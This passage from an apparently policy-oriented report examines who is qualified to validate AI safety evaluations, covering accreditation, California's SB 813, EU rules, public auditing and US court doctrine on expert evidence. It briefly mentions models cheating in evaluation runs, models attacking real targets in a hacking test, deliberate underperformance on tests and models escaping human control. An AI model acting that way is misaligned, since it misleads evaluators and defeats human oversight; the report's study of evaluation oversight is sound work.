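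*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes certification from accreditation. Certification usually recognises a person's competence after training and an exam, while accreditation recognises the competence of an organisation that assesses others. A licence goes further than either, because practising without one is illegal.

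Actuaries, who estimate the cost of future risks such as insurance claims, combine a general qualification with narrower ones. In the United States, an actuary who signs a formal opinion must have passed exams, gained at least three years of responsible actuarial experience and kept up 30 hours of continuing education a year. Signing the opinion on an insurer's annual accounts takes further education and experience in that kind of insurance. The profession's code of conduct also forbids actuaries to take on work they aren't qualified for, even if they hold the general credential. For example, an actuary who has spent a career on life insurance would need further education and experience before signing an opinion on the money set aside for hurricane damage.

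This rule depends largely on actuaries knowing the limits of their competence. They can easily recognise a hurricane policy, but the limits of a field are harder to see in safety evaluation. Virologists did badly on the Virology Capabilities Test even when the questions matched their specialities, so a virologist might not know they couldn't answer a question until they had tried.

Laboratory accreditation relies less on self-assessment. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, accreditation covers a stated scope, usually a list of particular tests, materials and methods. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water can't claim accreditation for measuring lead in paint. Assessors inspect the methods and watch staff at work. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and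 compares their results.

Accreditation for a stated scope would suit safety evaluations better than a general licence. One organisation might be accredited to check elicitation on software tasks, but not to judge whether a written biology test predicts what a novice can do in a laboratory. A reader could then see which of the six links a validator was qualified to check. Another body, acting as lead reviewer, would still have to answer for the conclusion as a whole.

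Proficiency testing would be harder to copy for AI evaluations, because it works best when the organiser knows the right answer. An organiser can add a measured amount of lead to a water sample, but nobody knows the true time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. An accreditation body could check that METR counted the runs in which the model cheated as it said it would, but could not say which of METR's three figures was right. The body could more easily plant known faults in an evaluation and see which validators found them.

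### What practitioners agree on

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit AI systems, evaluate models, work on technical standards or train and certify auditors. Nearly all of them favoured some form of certification or accreditation. They also agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, including data science and statistics; legal knowledge, including the ability to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification; and knowledge of risk management, including the ability to recognise when helping a client prepare for an audit would compromise the auditor's independence. They doubted that one person could have deep knowledge of all three and preferred teams of specialists.

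The interviewees agreed less about the work itself. Several with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve "audit" for reviews with precise standards and consequences, while others used it as a convenient label for many kinds of assessment. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, a certificate earned by testing chatbots is weak evidence that someone can test agents. The interviewees also disagreed about who should set standards, and people from several organisations thought their own was best placed to do it.

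The three skills are better suited to auditing ordinary commercial software than to validating a claim about biological weapons. A team could have all three and still accept a biology test with a wrong answer key. Several interviewees thought that chemical and biological threats, or deception by a model, may require other kinds of expertise.

Groves and colleagues therefore recommend modular certification, in which professionals earn separate "tracks" for different kinds of expertise, much as actuaries add specific qualifications to a general one. For example, every validator might take a common module on evidence and conflicts of interest, and then a track in elicitation, biosecurity or trial design.

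Someone would have to write and mark these modules, and existing standards are a poor guide. Several interviewees criticised ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, because assessors can check that a process exists without judging how well it works. One auditor complained that a company could meet some of its criteria with almost no effort or an enormous amount. A validator examined on such a standard might learn to check that a developer has an elicitation procedure but not to recognise weak elicitation.

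The interviews are better evidence of where practitioners disagree than of whether certification improves audits. The sample was small, and people who sell assurance or training could gain from a rule that requires credentials.

### How much a certificate would tell an outsider

Groups including BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors through their own programmes. How informative a certificate is depends on the quality of the exam and the share of applicants who are competent. Suppose an exam passes 90 per cent of competent applicants and 20 per cent of incompetent ones. If half the applicants are competent, about 82 per cent of those who pass will be competent. If only a tenth are competent, the figure falls to 33 per cent.

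The second case is a real possibility in a new and growing market. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance goods or services in Britain, but only around 80 specialise in it. They also cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. People who already assume that somebody has checked these products may not look closely at what a new certificate covers.

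One remedy is to supervise the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI companies and an "auditor of auditors" to oversee their work. The United States has a similar arrangement for financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can penalise them for poor work. Inspecting completed audits can reveal problems that an accreditation exam can't, such as an auditor giving in when a client objected to a finding.

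An overseer of AI auditors would need enough expertise to tell a bad audit from a good one, so it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the auditors. But unlike an ordinary outsider, it could compare many audits. If one firm never found weak elicitation and every other firm often did, the overseer would have a reason to examine that firm's work.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications she recommends, but her description of the gap is still fair.

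Desai thinks the job requires both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals such as her own auditors, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. In her view, neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Her example of progress is a joint offering announced by AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC. It pairs an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent retesting addresses one problem with certificates, that the product changes after the assessor leaves, but it doesn't establish whether the tests measure the right thing.

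### What the laws require of a validator

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, comes closest to an accreditation scheme for AI validators. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to submit evidence of their competence and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, which must consider doubts about its competence, cybersecurity lapses and false statements in its reports.

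The law leaves the definition of competence almost entirely to the agency. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable methods, and whether it has staff with "sufficient technical expertise". The law doesn't specify the field of expertise, such as biology, security or statistics. It also doesn't require a designation to have a stated scope, which laboratory accreditation does. The agency could add a scope, perhaps based on the methods each applicant lists. Otherwise, an organisation that is good at testing for hacking ability could use the same title when it reviews a claim about pathogens.

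For help with this, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and draw on existing audit standards. The engineers know a lot about how tests go wrong, but they work for the companies whose claims the new organisations will check.

Earlier drafts gave the designation more weight. In one version collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued over harm could have used certification by an approved body as a defence. A later draft reduced this to a presumption, open to challenge, that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in such a case but doesn't settle it. Lawmakers were probably wise to weaken the effect of certification, because no one had yet decided what makes a certifier competent.

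Those drafts also required applicants to explain their approach to named dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that escape human control. A draft from the summer of 2026 would have set up a commission to write the standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that draft, lists seven commission members, including the president of the state's accountancy board, the attorney general and representatives of two AI businesses. Only one seat required experience in AI safety research. The final law has neither the commission nor the list of dangers.

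Using the new organisations is voluntary, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and, according to CIO Dive, includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards concern an auditor's conduct, and someone could meet all of them without knowing how to tell whether a model had deliberately underperformed in a test.

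The audits covered by both laws mostly check compliance, as will the annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An experienced auditor can often do this well without a background in AI, for example by checking that a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results to the right people. Judging whether those tests support the safety claim is scientific work that requires different expertise.

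The European Union is more specific about expertise in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suggests a doctorate or three years of applied work in a relevant field as suitable backgrounds. Outside evaluators need substantial expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. A developer may go without them if it has searched and found nobody qualified, so a shortage of experts can remove the outside check.

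The EU also has a scientific panel to advise the officials who enforce the AI Act and to alert them to dangerous models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers and to have scientific or technical expertise in AI. An AI researcher who knows no virology could therefore qualify more easily than a virologist who knows little about AI, though the European Commission can look for people who know both.

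### When a public body should do the checking

Governments could also do the work themselves. A public body doesn't depend on a developer for its income, and the law can give it access to secret information and the power to demand documents. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aviation, finance and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, to find out when governments audit directly and when they leave auditing to private firms.

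They consider the industry, then the demand for auditing, then the type of audit. For the first two steps, they look at how uncertain and severe the risks are, how much the public cares about them, and how large and concentrated the market is. They also look at what each audit involves, including how intrusive it has to be, how sensitive the information is and how rare the necessary skills are. Public bodies tended to play a larger role where risks were severe or uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. A market with a few large companies also favoured public auditing, because a government can keep up with a few audits even if it is slow to hire.

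Nuclear cybersecurity illustrates the pattern. An attack could be catastrophic, much of the information is restricted, and there are few operators. Public bodies judge the audits and share evidence collection with the operators' staff.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that require partial (grey-box) or full (white-box) access to a model's internal workings. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at black-box tests, in which the tester can only send the model requests and read its replies. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for auditing.

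This research describes what governments have done, which may differ from what works. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how effective the nine systems were. They also had to use rough substitutes for some factors, such as the number of news search results to measure public concern and typical salaries to measure how rare a skill is. The study is therefore more useful for identifying the questions a government should ask than for answering them.

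Public status doesn't guarantee competence, either. Stein and colleagues note that public bodies tend to build expertise when the public cares about a risk, and that their resources are inflexible. Britain's AISI is among the most experienced public testers of AI, yet it left a hacking test connected to the internet and took three days to notice that models were attacking real targets. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has long delegated much of its certification work to aircraft makers' employees, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for delegating too much to Boeing.

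*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a related Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, considers who should design the tests. It recommends first asking who is capable, which depends on expertise in the risk and in testing, access to the model and to any classified information, and money. Among the capable, a government should then prefer those who can work quickly and whose interests are close enough to the public's. If a developer has the right skills but a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it could detect a bad test. The memo applies these criteria to three cases.

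| Evaluation | What matters most | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed help with advanced biological weapons, tested with deep access to the model | The work may need classified information, and government experts know the subject | Public bodies |
| Help with biological weapons from unclassified information, tested in trials with people | The work needs subject experts but no special access to the model | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers |
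| Misuse for hacking, tested through ordinary access to the model | Expertise exists both inside and outside government | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers |

In the second case, the memo assumes that designing trials with human participants would be fairly cheap because it needs subject expertise but little technical work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests otherwise, because its designers misjudged one target and its main result was inconclusive. Designing such a trial takes statisticians and experienced laboratory staff, and probably a pilot study.

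The memo also isn't independent support for Stein and colleagues, since three of them co-wrote it and it adapts their framework. Its other authors include staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, the kind of outside group it recommends that governments fund.

Developing a test is a different job from validating one, and when a public body does both, its work can be hard to check. If a government agency writes a classified biology test, few outsiders can assess whether the test is any good. A second team with security clearance would have to review it, ideally from another agency or an allied country. The case for public bodies is strongest where secrecy or the need for deep access rules out most private validators, but there the public also has to trust that the agency is competent.

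### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City required audits of AI before anyone had settled what makes an auditor competent. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city's rules exclude any auditor who has helped to build or use the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but they don't require an exam, a licence or any minimum experience.

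The required measurement takes little skill. To calculate the impact ratio, the auditor divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.67. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed objected that the law ignores whether a tool is accurate. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample but be useless for finding good employees.

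In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports for only 18 (about 5 per cent). The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool meets that test, so an outsider who finds no report usually can't tell whether the employer was exempt or ignored the law.

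New York City's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, did not resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors had looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied mainly on complaints, although job applicants often have no way of knowing that software rejected them.

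This is a poor test of accreditation, because the city didn't accredit anyone. Better auditors could not have examined tools that employers never submitted, and they would have needed little of their skill if they only had to calculate a ratio. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Some of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed still thought the law had helped make audits normal, while others worried that weak standards turn audits into a formality.

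Frontier AI would avoid part of the problem because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator would know whom to check. Narrow measurement is a greater danger. If a state requires auditors only to confirm that a developer ran the tests in its safety policy, an accredited auditor could truthfully approve a biology evaluation full of wrong answers. A law that relies on accredited validators must therefore require them to judge whether the tests support the safety claim, and to be accredited for the kind of test they are judging.

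## How courts decide which experts count

Before an accreditation body can vouch for a validator, it has to decide whose judgment to accept on whether a testing method is sound. Model evaluators might argue that only people who run such tests understand them well enough to judge them. A critic might answer that those people's careers and contracts depend on the method. American courts have dealt with the same argument for over a century. Either side in a trial can call expert witnesses, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear them. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, contrasts these experts with lay witnesses, who testify about events they know of personally. Jurors can often tell whether a lay witness is plausible, but they can rarely check an expert's science.

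Judges have to decide separately whether an expert witness has the training or experience to give an opinion and whether the method behind the opinion is reliable, since skilled practitioners can use unreliable methods and amateurs can misuse good ones.

### From general acceptance to Rule 702

According to Perlego's *Historical Context of the Frye Standard*, most early courts considered only the expert's qualifications and whether the subject was beyond an average juror's knowledge.

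That changed with *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted the psychologist William Marston to testify that Frye had passed a lie detection test based on changes in blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court agreed. The opinion, which Harvard Wiki reproduces, requires the principle behind expert testimony to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The judges found that the test lacked this standing among "physiological and psychological authorities", a broader group than the few people, including Marston, who used blood pressure to detect lies.

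The rule spread to federal and state courts, as LSU Law Center's *The Frye Rule* explains, but the result depends heavily on how a judge defines the field. Almost any method will pass if the field includes only the people who use it, because people who doubt a method don't take it up. A very wide field will include scientists who have never examined the method. The rule can also exclude good work that is too new for most scientists to know about.

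In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the use of general acceptance among scientists as the sole test for admitting scientific testimony in federal courts. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's limb defects. Published studies of patients had found no such link, so the families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and their own reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts rejected this evidence, partly because scientists did not generally accept unpublished reanalysis. The Supreme Court told them to consider the reliability of the reasoning more broadly. It suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists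 accept it. Judges can weigh these factors differently in each case.

The families still lost when the case returned to the appeals court in 1995. The judges excluded the evidence again, partly because the experts had formed their opinions for the lawsuit rather than through independent research.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) then extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the family's expert blamed a defect. He had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for ten years at the tyre maker Michelin, and the trial judge did not doubt his qualifications. He looked for four signs that the owner had misused the tyre and inferred a defect unless he found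 at least two. The Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision to exclude him, noting that nothing in the record showed that other experts used this rule. It also warned that general acceptance does not help when the discipline itself is unreliable, such as astrology.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires that expert testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Before an amendment took effect in December 2023, some judges had admitted weak testimony and left the jury to sort out its faults. The amendment makes clear that the side offering an expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, adds that the amendment stresses that an opinion must not go beyond what the method can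 support. It also says that trial courts still struggle to decide how closely to examine controversial science.

State courts make their own rules. California and New York kept the general acceptance test, while New Jersey adopted a *Daubert*-type test for criminal cases in 2023. State rulings are the most useful for AI evaluation because a judge who applies general acceptance has to say whose acceptance is needed.

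### People who vouch for their own method

In *People v. Kelly* (1976), the Supreme Court of California considered voiceprints, graphs of recorded speech that an examiner compares by eye to identify a speaker. Prosecutors had used them to link Robert Kelly to threatening telephone calls. Their only witness to the method's reliability was Lieutenant Ernest Nash, who ran the Michigan State Police's voice identification unit.

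The court overturned the conviction. Nash had compared voiceprints for years, but he was a technician, and the judges did not think his experience qualified him to describe what scientists believed. They also doubted that any single witness could represent a scientific community, especially one who had built his career on the technique. Prosecutors remained free to offer better evidence in later cases. Three years later, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended great caution in using voice identification in court.

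New York's highest court faced a similar problem with an institution in *People v. Williams*. The New York City medical examiner's laboratory had run standard tests on a mixture of DNA from a gun, and they did not link it to Cadman Williams. The laboratory then used low copy number testing, which copies very small traces of DNA through 31 cycles instead of 28, and analysed the result with a program it had written, the Forensic Statistical Tool. This analysis strongly supported the conclusion that the mixture included Williams's DNA. The trial judge admitted it without a hearing on whether scientists accepted either method.

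In *People v Williams* (2020), Judge Fahey wrote for the majority that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the laboratory's DNA analysis program. Prosecutors had argued that the program merely combined formulas that scientists already accepted. But people can combine sound formulas badly, and outsiders could not check because the laboratory kept the program to itself. "The sole developer and the sole user are the same," Fahey wrote. A state subcommittee of scientists had approved the program, but Fahey thought this endorsement too narrow to replace review by the wider community, and he noted that some of the reviewers behind it worked for the agency that developed the program. He wrote that the program needed support from people "with no professional interest in its acceptance".

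Prosecutors could also point to about ten trial judges who had allowed low copy number testing. Fahey found that these rulings all went back to one earlier decision, which had relied heavily on the laboratory's own material. Together, the rulings therefore gave the test little more support than that one decision did. Safety evaluations could easily gather endorsements in the same way if several reviewers cite an earlier review and none of them re-examines the test.

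Chief Judge Janet DiFiore agreed that Williams deserved a hearing, but she thought the majority had undervalued the state's oversight. Her own concern was that the laboratory appeared to have validated its procedure for mixtures containing at least 25 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), while one sample from the gun contained only 17.2. Even approval from independent scientists would not have covered a sample outside the tested range.

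The court did not rule that either method was unreliable. It also let the conviction stand, because video footage and witnesses provided overwhelming evidence against Williams.

### Whether outsiders need to see the code

Two years later, the same court accepted TrueAllele, DNA software made by Cybergenetics. The software's developer had taken part in most of the research supporting it. Police laboratories often ignore DNA signals below a certain strength because they may be noise, but TrueAllele uses all the signals and calculates how well different explanations fit them.

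The police laboratory and TrueAllele got very different results for a sample from the back of a murdered man's collar. The laboratory calculated a 1 in 1,088 chance that its test would include an unrelated person. TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion (170 followed by 18 zeros) in favour of John Wakefield having contributed to the sample. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the DNA data would be under two explanations. The court described it as how much more probable it was that Wakefield contributed, a slip that a statistician would have caught. That description is correct only if the two explanations were equally likely before anyone looked at the DNA.

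In *People v. John Wakefield* (2022), Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority that the trial judge could reasonably find that the relevant scientists accepted the software. About 25 studies had tested it, including on samples whose contributors were known. Mark Perlin, the company's founder, had been involved in most of them, but laboratories had carried out four independently. A federal standards institute had used the software to examine its own reference materials, and a state commission had approved it. Wakefield's lawyers called no expert at the hearing. DiFiore therefore treated Perlin's involvement as a reason for caution but not for excluding the results.

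The lawyers had also asked for TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of source code, which Cybergenetics called a trade secret. DiFiore ruled that the judge could assess scientific acceptance without the code, because the studies had measured how well the software performed. She also rejected a claim that the code was a witness whom Wakefield had a right to confront. He could question Perlin and the laboratory analyst instead.

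Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed about the software, though she too would have upheld the conviction because of the other evidence. She pointed out that Perlin had taken part in all nine validation studies that prosecutors introduced. TrueAllele had also gone through 25 versions, the company had not kept the old ones, and only one of the published studies identified the version it had tested. Readers therefore could not be sure the studies applied to the version used on Wakefield's samples. Safety evaluations have the same problem when a developer updates a model after testing it.

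The judges disagreed about whether good results on known samples are enough. Such tests show how software performs in the conditions they cover, but they can easily miss a rare bug. If a bug affects one mixture in 1,000, a laboratory that tests 500 mixtures chosen at random has about a 61 per cent chance of never triggering it. A programmer might find the bug in an afternoon by reading the code, but could not tell from the code alone how accurate the software is on real DNA.

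In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant who wanted to challenge the DNA-analysis software TrueAllele be given access to its code, with restrictions to protect the company's secrets. The court left the software's reliability undecided, reasoning that judges could not properly assess it until the defence had a chance to check whether the code carried out the science correctly. TrueAllele depends on software engineering as well as genetics, so approval by DNA scientists alone might not be enough.

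A federal case in New York supports this reasoning. In 2016, the judge ordered the city laboratory to give defence experts the code of its Forensic Statistical Tool. One of them found an undocumented step that discarded some data in certain cases. Users of the program had no obvious way of knowing about this step, though its discovery did not prove that any particular result was wrong.

The judges in these rulings wanted two kinds of outsider. In *Kelly* and *Williams*, they wanted people with no stake in the method, even if they worked in the same field as its users. In *Pickett*, they wanted people from another discipline. A validator can be one kind of outsider without being the other. An academic who evaluates models may have no ties to a developer but share its assumptions about testing, while a virologist paid by the developer brings different knowledge but has a financial interest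 in the result.

### When a method belongs to two fields

The New Jersey Supreme Court required approval from a second discipline in a case about shaken baby syndrome. Doctors had long treated three signs in an infant (bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retina and abnormal brain function) as evidence that someone had shaken the child violently. Prosecutors charged two fathers after the same doctor made this diagnosis in each man's son. Neither child showed signs that his head had hit anything.

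Justice Pierre-Louis (2025), in *State v. Darryl Nieves*, traced the theory that shaking can injure infants to a 1968 experiment. The neurosurgeon Ayub Ommaya strapped anaesthetised monkeys to a carriage and simulated car crashes at 30 miles an hour. The whiplash injured their brains even without a direct blow to the head. Two other doctors then used his findings to argue for the theory, but they did not measure how much force a person could produce by shaking an infant.

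In 1987, the neurosurgeon Ann-Christine Duhaime and her colleagues used models of infants to try to measure the acceleration that shaking causes. Shaking produced an average peak of about 9 g (nine times the acceleration of gravity), and striking the model's head against a surface produced about 428 g. The figure for shaking was well below the level that had caused head injuries in animals. In 2002, Ommaya criticised how others had used his experiment.

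Paediatricians still supported the diagnosis, and the state argued that their views mattered more than those of experts in biomechanics, the study of forces on the body. Pierre-Louis rejected this argument for the majority, writing that a scientific community is either relevant or not, because a judge has no workable way to give one community 20 or 30 per cent of the weight. The state therefore had to show general acceptance among both doctors and biomechanical engineers. It had called no biomechanics expert, and it conceded that engineers disagreed about whether shaking alone could cause the injuries. The court kept the diagnosis out of both trials.

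The New Jersey Appellate Division had reached the same result in 2023 in *State of New Jersey v. Darryl Nieves*, calling for "cross-disciplinary validation" when a theory combines several sciences. In *People v. Lemons* (2024), which Pierre-Louis discusses, the Supreme Court of Michigan similarly ruled that doctors could not decide whether biomechanical research was valid, and that an engineer could not testify about medical causes outside their expertise.

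Justice Rachel Wainer Apter dissented, pointing out that every major discipline involved in diagnosing and treating these injuries endorsed the diagnosis, and that every other state allowed the testimony. In her view, the majority had let a few engineers veto a medical consensus, and a jury should have heard both sides. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Bans ‘Shaken Baby Syndrome’ Evidence in Nationwide First* (2025) reports that the decision was the first of its kind in the country. *New Jersey Supreme Court opinion*, by Michigan defense lawyers at the State Appellate Defender Office, reports that defendants elsewhere have begun to cite the decision, so its influence may grow.

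Pierre-Louis relied heavily on the theory's origins in biomechanics. This is the weaker part of her reasoning, since the field where an idea started may not be the best one to test it now. A better reason for including engineers is that the diagnosis includes a claim about force. A doctor can observe bleeding but cannot tell from the bleeding alone whether a person is strong enough to cause it by shaking.

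The dissent's worry about vetoes is also reasonable, because requiring approval from more fields makes it harder for any method to pass. Suppose each field independently accepts 90 per cent of sound methods and 30 per cent of unsound ones. If the law requires approval from two fields, 81 per cent of sound methods and 9 per cent of unsound ones pass. If it requires approval from four, fewer than 1 per cent of unsound methods pass, but about a third of sound ones fail. The stricter rule makes sense when accepting an unsound method is much worse than rejecting a sound one, as when someone may go to prison.

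The majority also had to decide what to do when the best experiment is impossible. Researchers cannot shake infants to see what happens, so some used the confessions of people accused of abuse. Pierre-Louis thought this a poor substitute because some confessions are false and others are incomplete. Someone who both shook a child and hit the child's head might admit only to the shaking. She accepted that a perfect test may never exist but did not think this allowed the state to fill the gap with assumptions. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon have a similar gap, and a weak substitute is still weak evidence even when a better test is difficult to run.

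The ruling covers only shaking without impact. It applied the general acceptance test because the case began before New Jersey changed its rule. Prosecutors may try again with new research under the current test.

### Experience and tests of accuracy

In both *Frye* and *Nieves*, the court treated experts' agreement as a sign that a method works. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised Barack Obama, argued for looking directly at accuracy. Its report covers forensic methods for comparing fingerprints, bullets, bite marks and DNA mixtures.

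The advisers distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show it can give repeatable and accurate results. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case could use it well and did. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, the advisers wanted studies in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. They insisted that experience, certification, accreditation and codes of ethics cannot replace such studies.

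Fingerprint comparison passed this test, but with more errors than many jurors might expect. The rate of false matches could be as high as one in 306 cases according to one study, and one in 18 according to another. Bite mark comparison failed badly. The advisers found that examiners could not even agree reliably on whether an injury was a human bite. Bite mark examiners had trained, certified one another and testified for decades, so a judge who asked only them would have found general acceptance of the method.

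The Department of Justice objected in 2021 that this kind of study is not the only way to establish that a method is valid or to estimate its error rate. It has a point, since examiners may behave differently when they know they are in a study, and test samples may be easier or harder than those from real crimes. These problems are reasons to design better studies, but they don't make an examiner's confidence a good measure of accuracy, especially when examiners rarely find out whether they were right.

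Judges can still disagree about DNA software even when such studies exist. The advisers wanted groups unconnected with the developers to test the programs on a wide range of mixtures. In *Wakefield*, DiFiore and Rivera both cited the report to support opposing views. DiFiore thought the existing studies followed the scientific method described in the report, while Rivera stressed the report's warning that someone must check whether software carries out its method correctly.

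### What carries over to AI evaluations

None of these rulings is about AI safety or whether a product was safe to release, so any lesson for safety evaluations is an inference. The most useful lesson is probably that the people who use a method should help judge it but should not be the only judges. Model evaluators understand elicitation better than anyone else, just as Nash understood voiceprints. Their agreement that a test is good would be stronger evidence if people with no stake in it had examined it too.

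*Nieves* offers a way to choose which other fields to include. A validator can list the factual claims that an evaluation depends on and identify the disciplines that study each one. A field isn't relevant just because its members have opinions about AI. If an evaluation depends on the claim that written questions can reveal a novice's ability to grow a virus, the relevant disciplines include virology and measurement science, even if model evaluators wrote the test.

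The considerations in *Daubert* can also serve as questions for a validator, though current evaluations would struggle with several of them.

| Consideration | Question about an AI evaluation | Present difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone checked whether the scores predict what happens outside the test? | Many dangerous behaviours are too rare, or too harmful, to check directly |
| Peer review | Have people outside the company and its contractors examined the design? | Developers keep many test questions and transcripts secret |
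| Error rate | How often does the test miss an ability that the model has? | Testers seldom know the model's true ability |
| Standards | Did the testers fix their rules on budgets, attempts and cheating in advance? | Reasonable rules can give very different scores, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Acceptance | Do the fields whose knowledge the claim depends on accept the method? | People disagree about which fields those are |

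The dispute over TrueAllele's code applies only partly to AI models. A programmer can read ordinary source code and see what it does, but nobody can yet read a large AI model's internal numbers in the same way. The harnesses, scoring programs and task files used to test the model are ordinary code and text, however, and a reviewer who reads them can find faults that don't show in the score. Such a reviewer might have noticed, for example, the check that was apparently missing from OpenAI's scoring system in the Hugging Face case. A developer could let reviewers see this material under confidentiality terms, much as the court in *Pickett* protected Cybergenetics.

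Courts are a poor model in other ways. A judge who admits an expert decides only that the jury may hear the testimony. The other side can then cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the jury can reject the testimony. A developer's safety claim usually faces no such opponent before release, so a validator has to provide some of that scrutiny. Rule 702 also allows a judge to admit testimony that is only slightly more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements, which would be a weak basis for releasing a model that might help someone cause a disaster.

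Time is another difference. More than 50 years passed between the first papers on shaken babies and the decision in *Nieves*, while developers replace their leading models within months. A new testing method may be obsolete before several scientific communities have judged it. Developers could reduce the delay by asking the relevant fields to approve a general method, such as a way to run trials with novices, and having a smaller group check each new use. DiFiore's point about the 17.2 picograms would still apply, because someone would have to confirm that the new model and task fall within the range the earlier approval covered.

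The effect of a strict test also depends on who must meet it. In *Nieves* it restrained prosecutors, but in *Daubert* it kept out evidence from families who said a product had harmed their children. Requiring widely accepted methods protects the public when a developer must prove that its model is safe, but it could suppress an early warning based on a new method when an outside researcher must prove that the model is dangerous. Regulators could reasonably accept a method as grounds for further investigation or temporary precautions before they accept it as proof of safety.

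A judge may eventually have to apply these rules to AI evaluations. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns alleged losses of control, and either side might want people who test models to testify. If the case is tried in state court, *Kelly* would probably govern any new scientific technique those witnesses relied on. An evaluator who invented a test could then explain how it works, but the side calling that evaluator would be wise to have someone else testify that other scientists accept it.

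## How narrow specialists can jointly certify a broad claim

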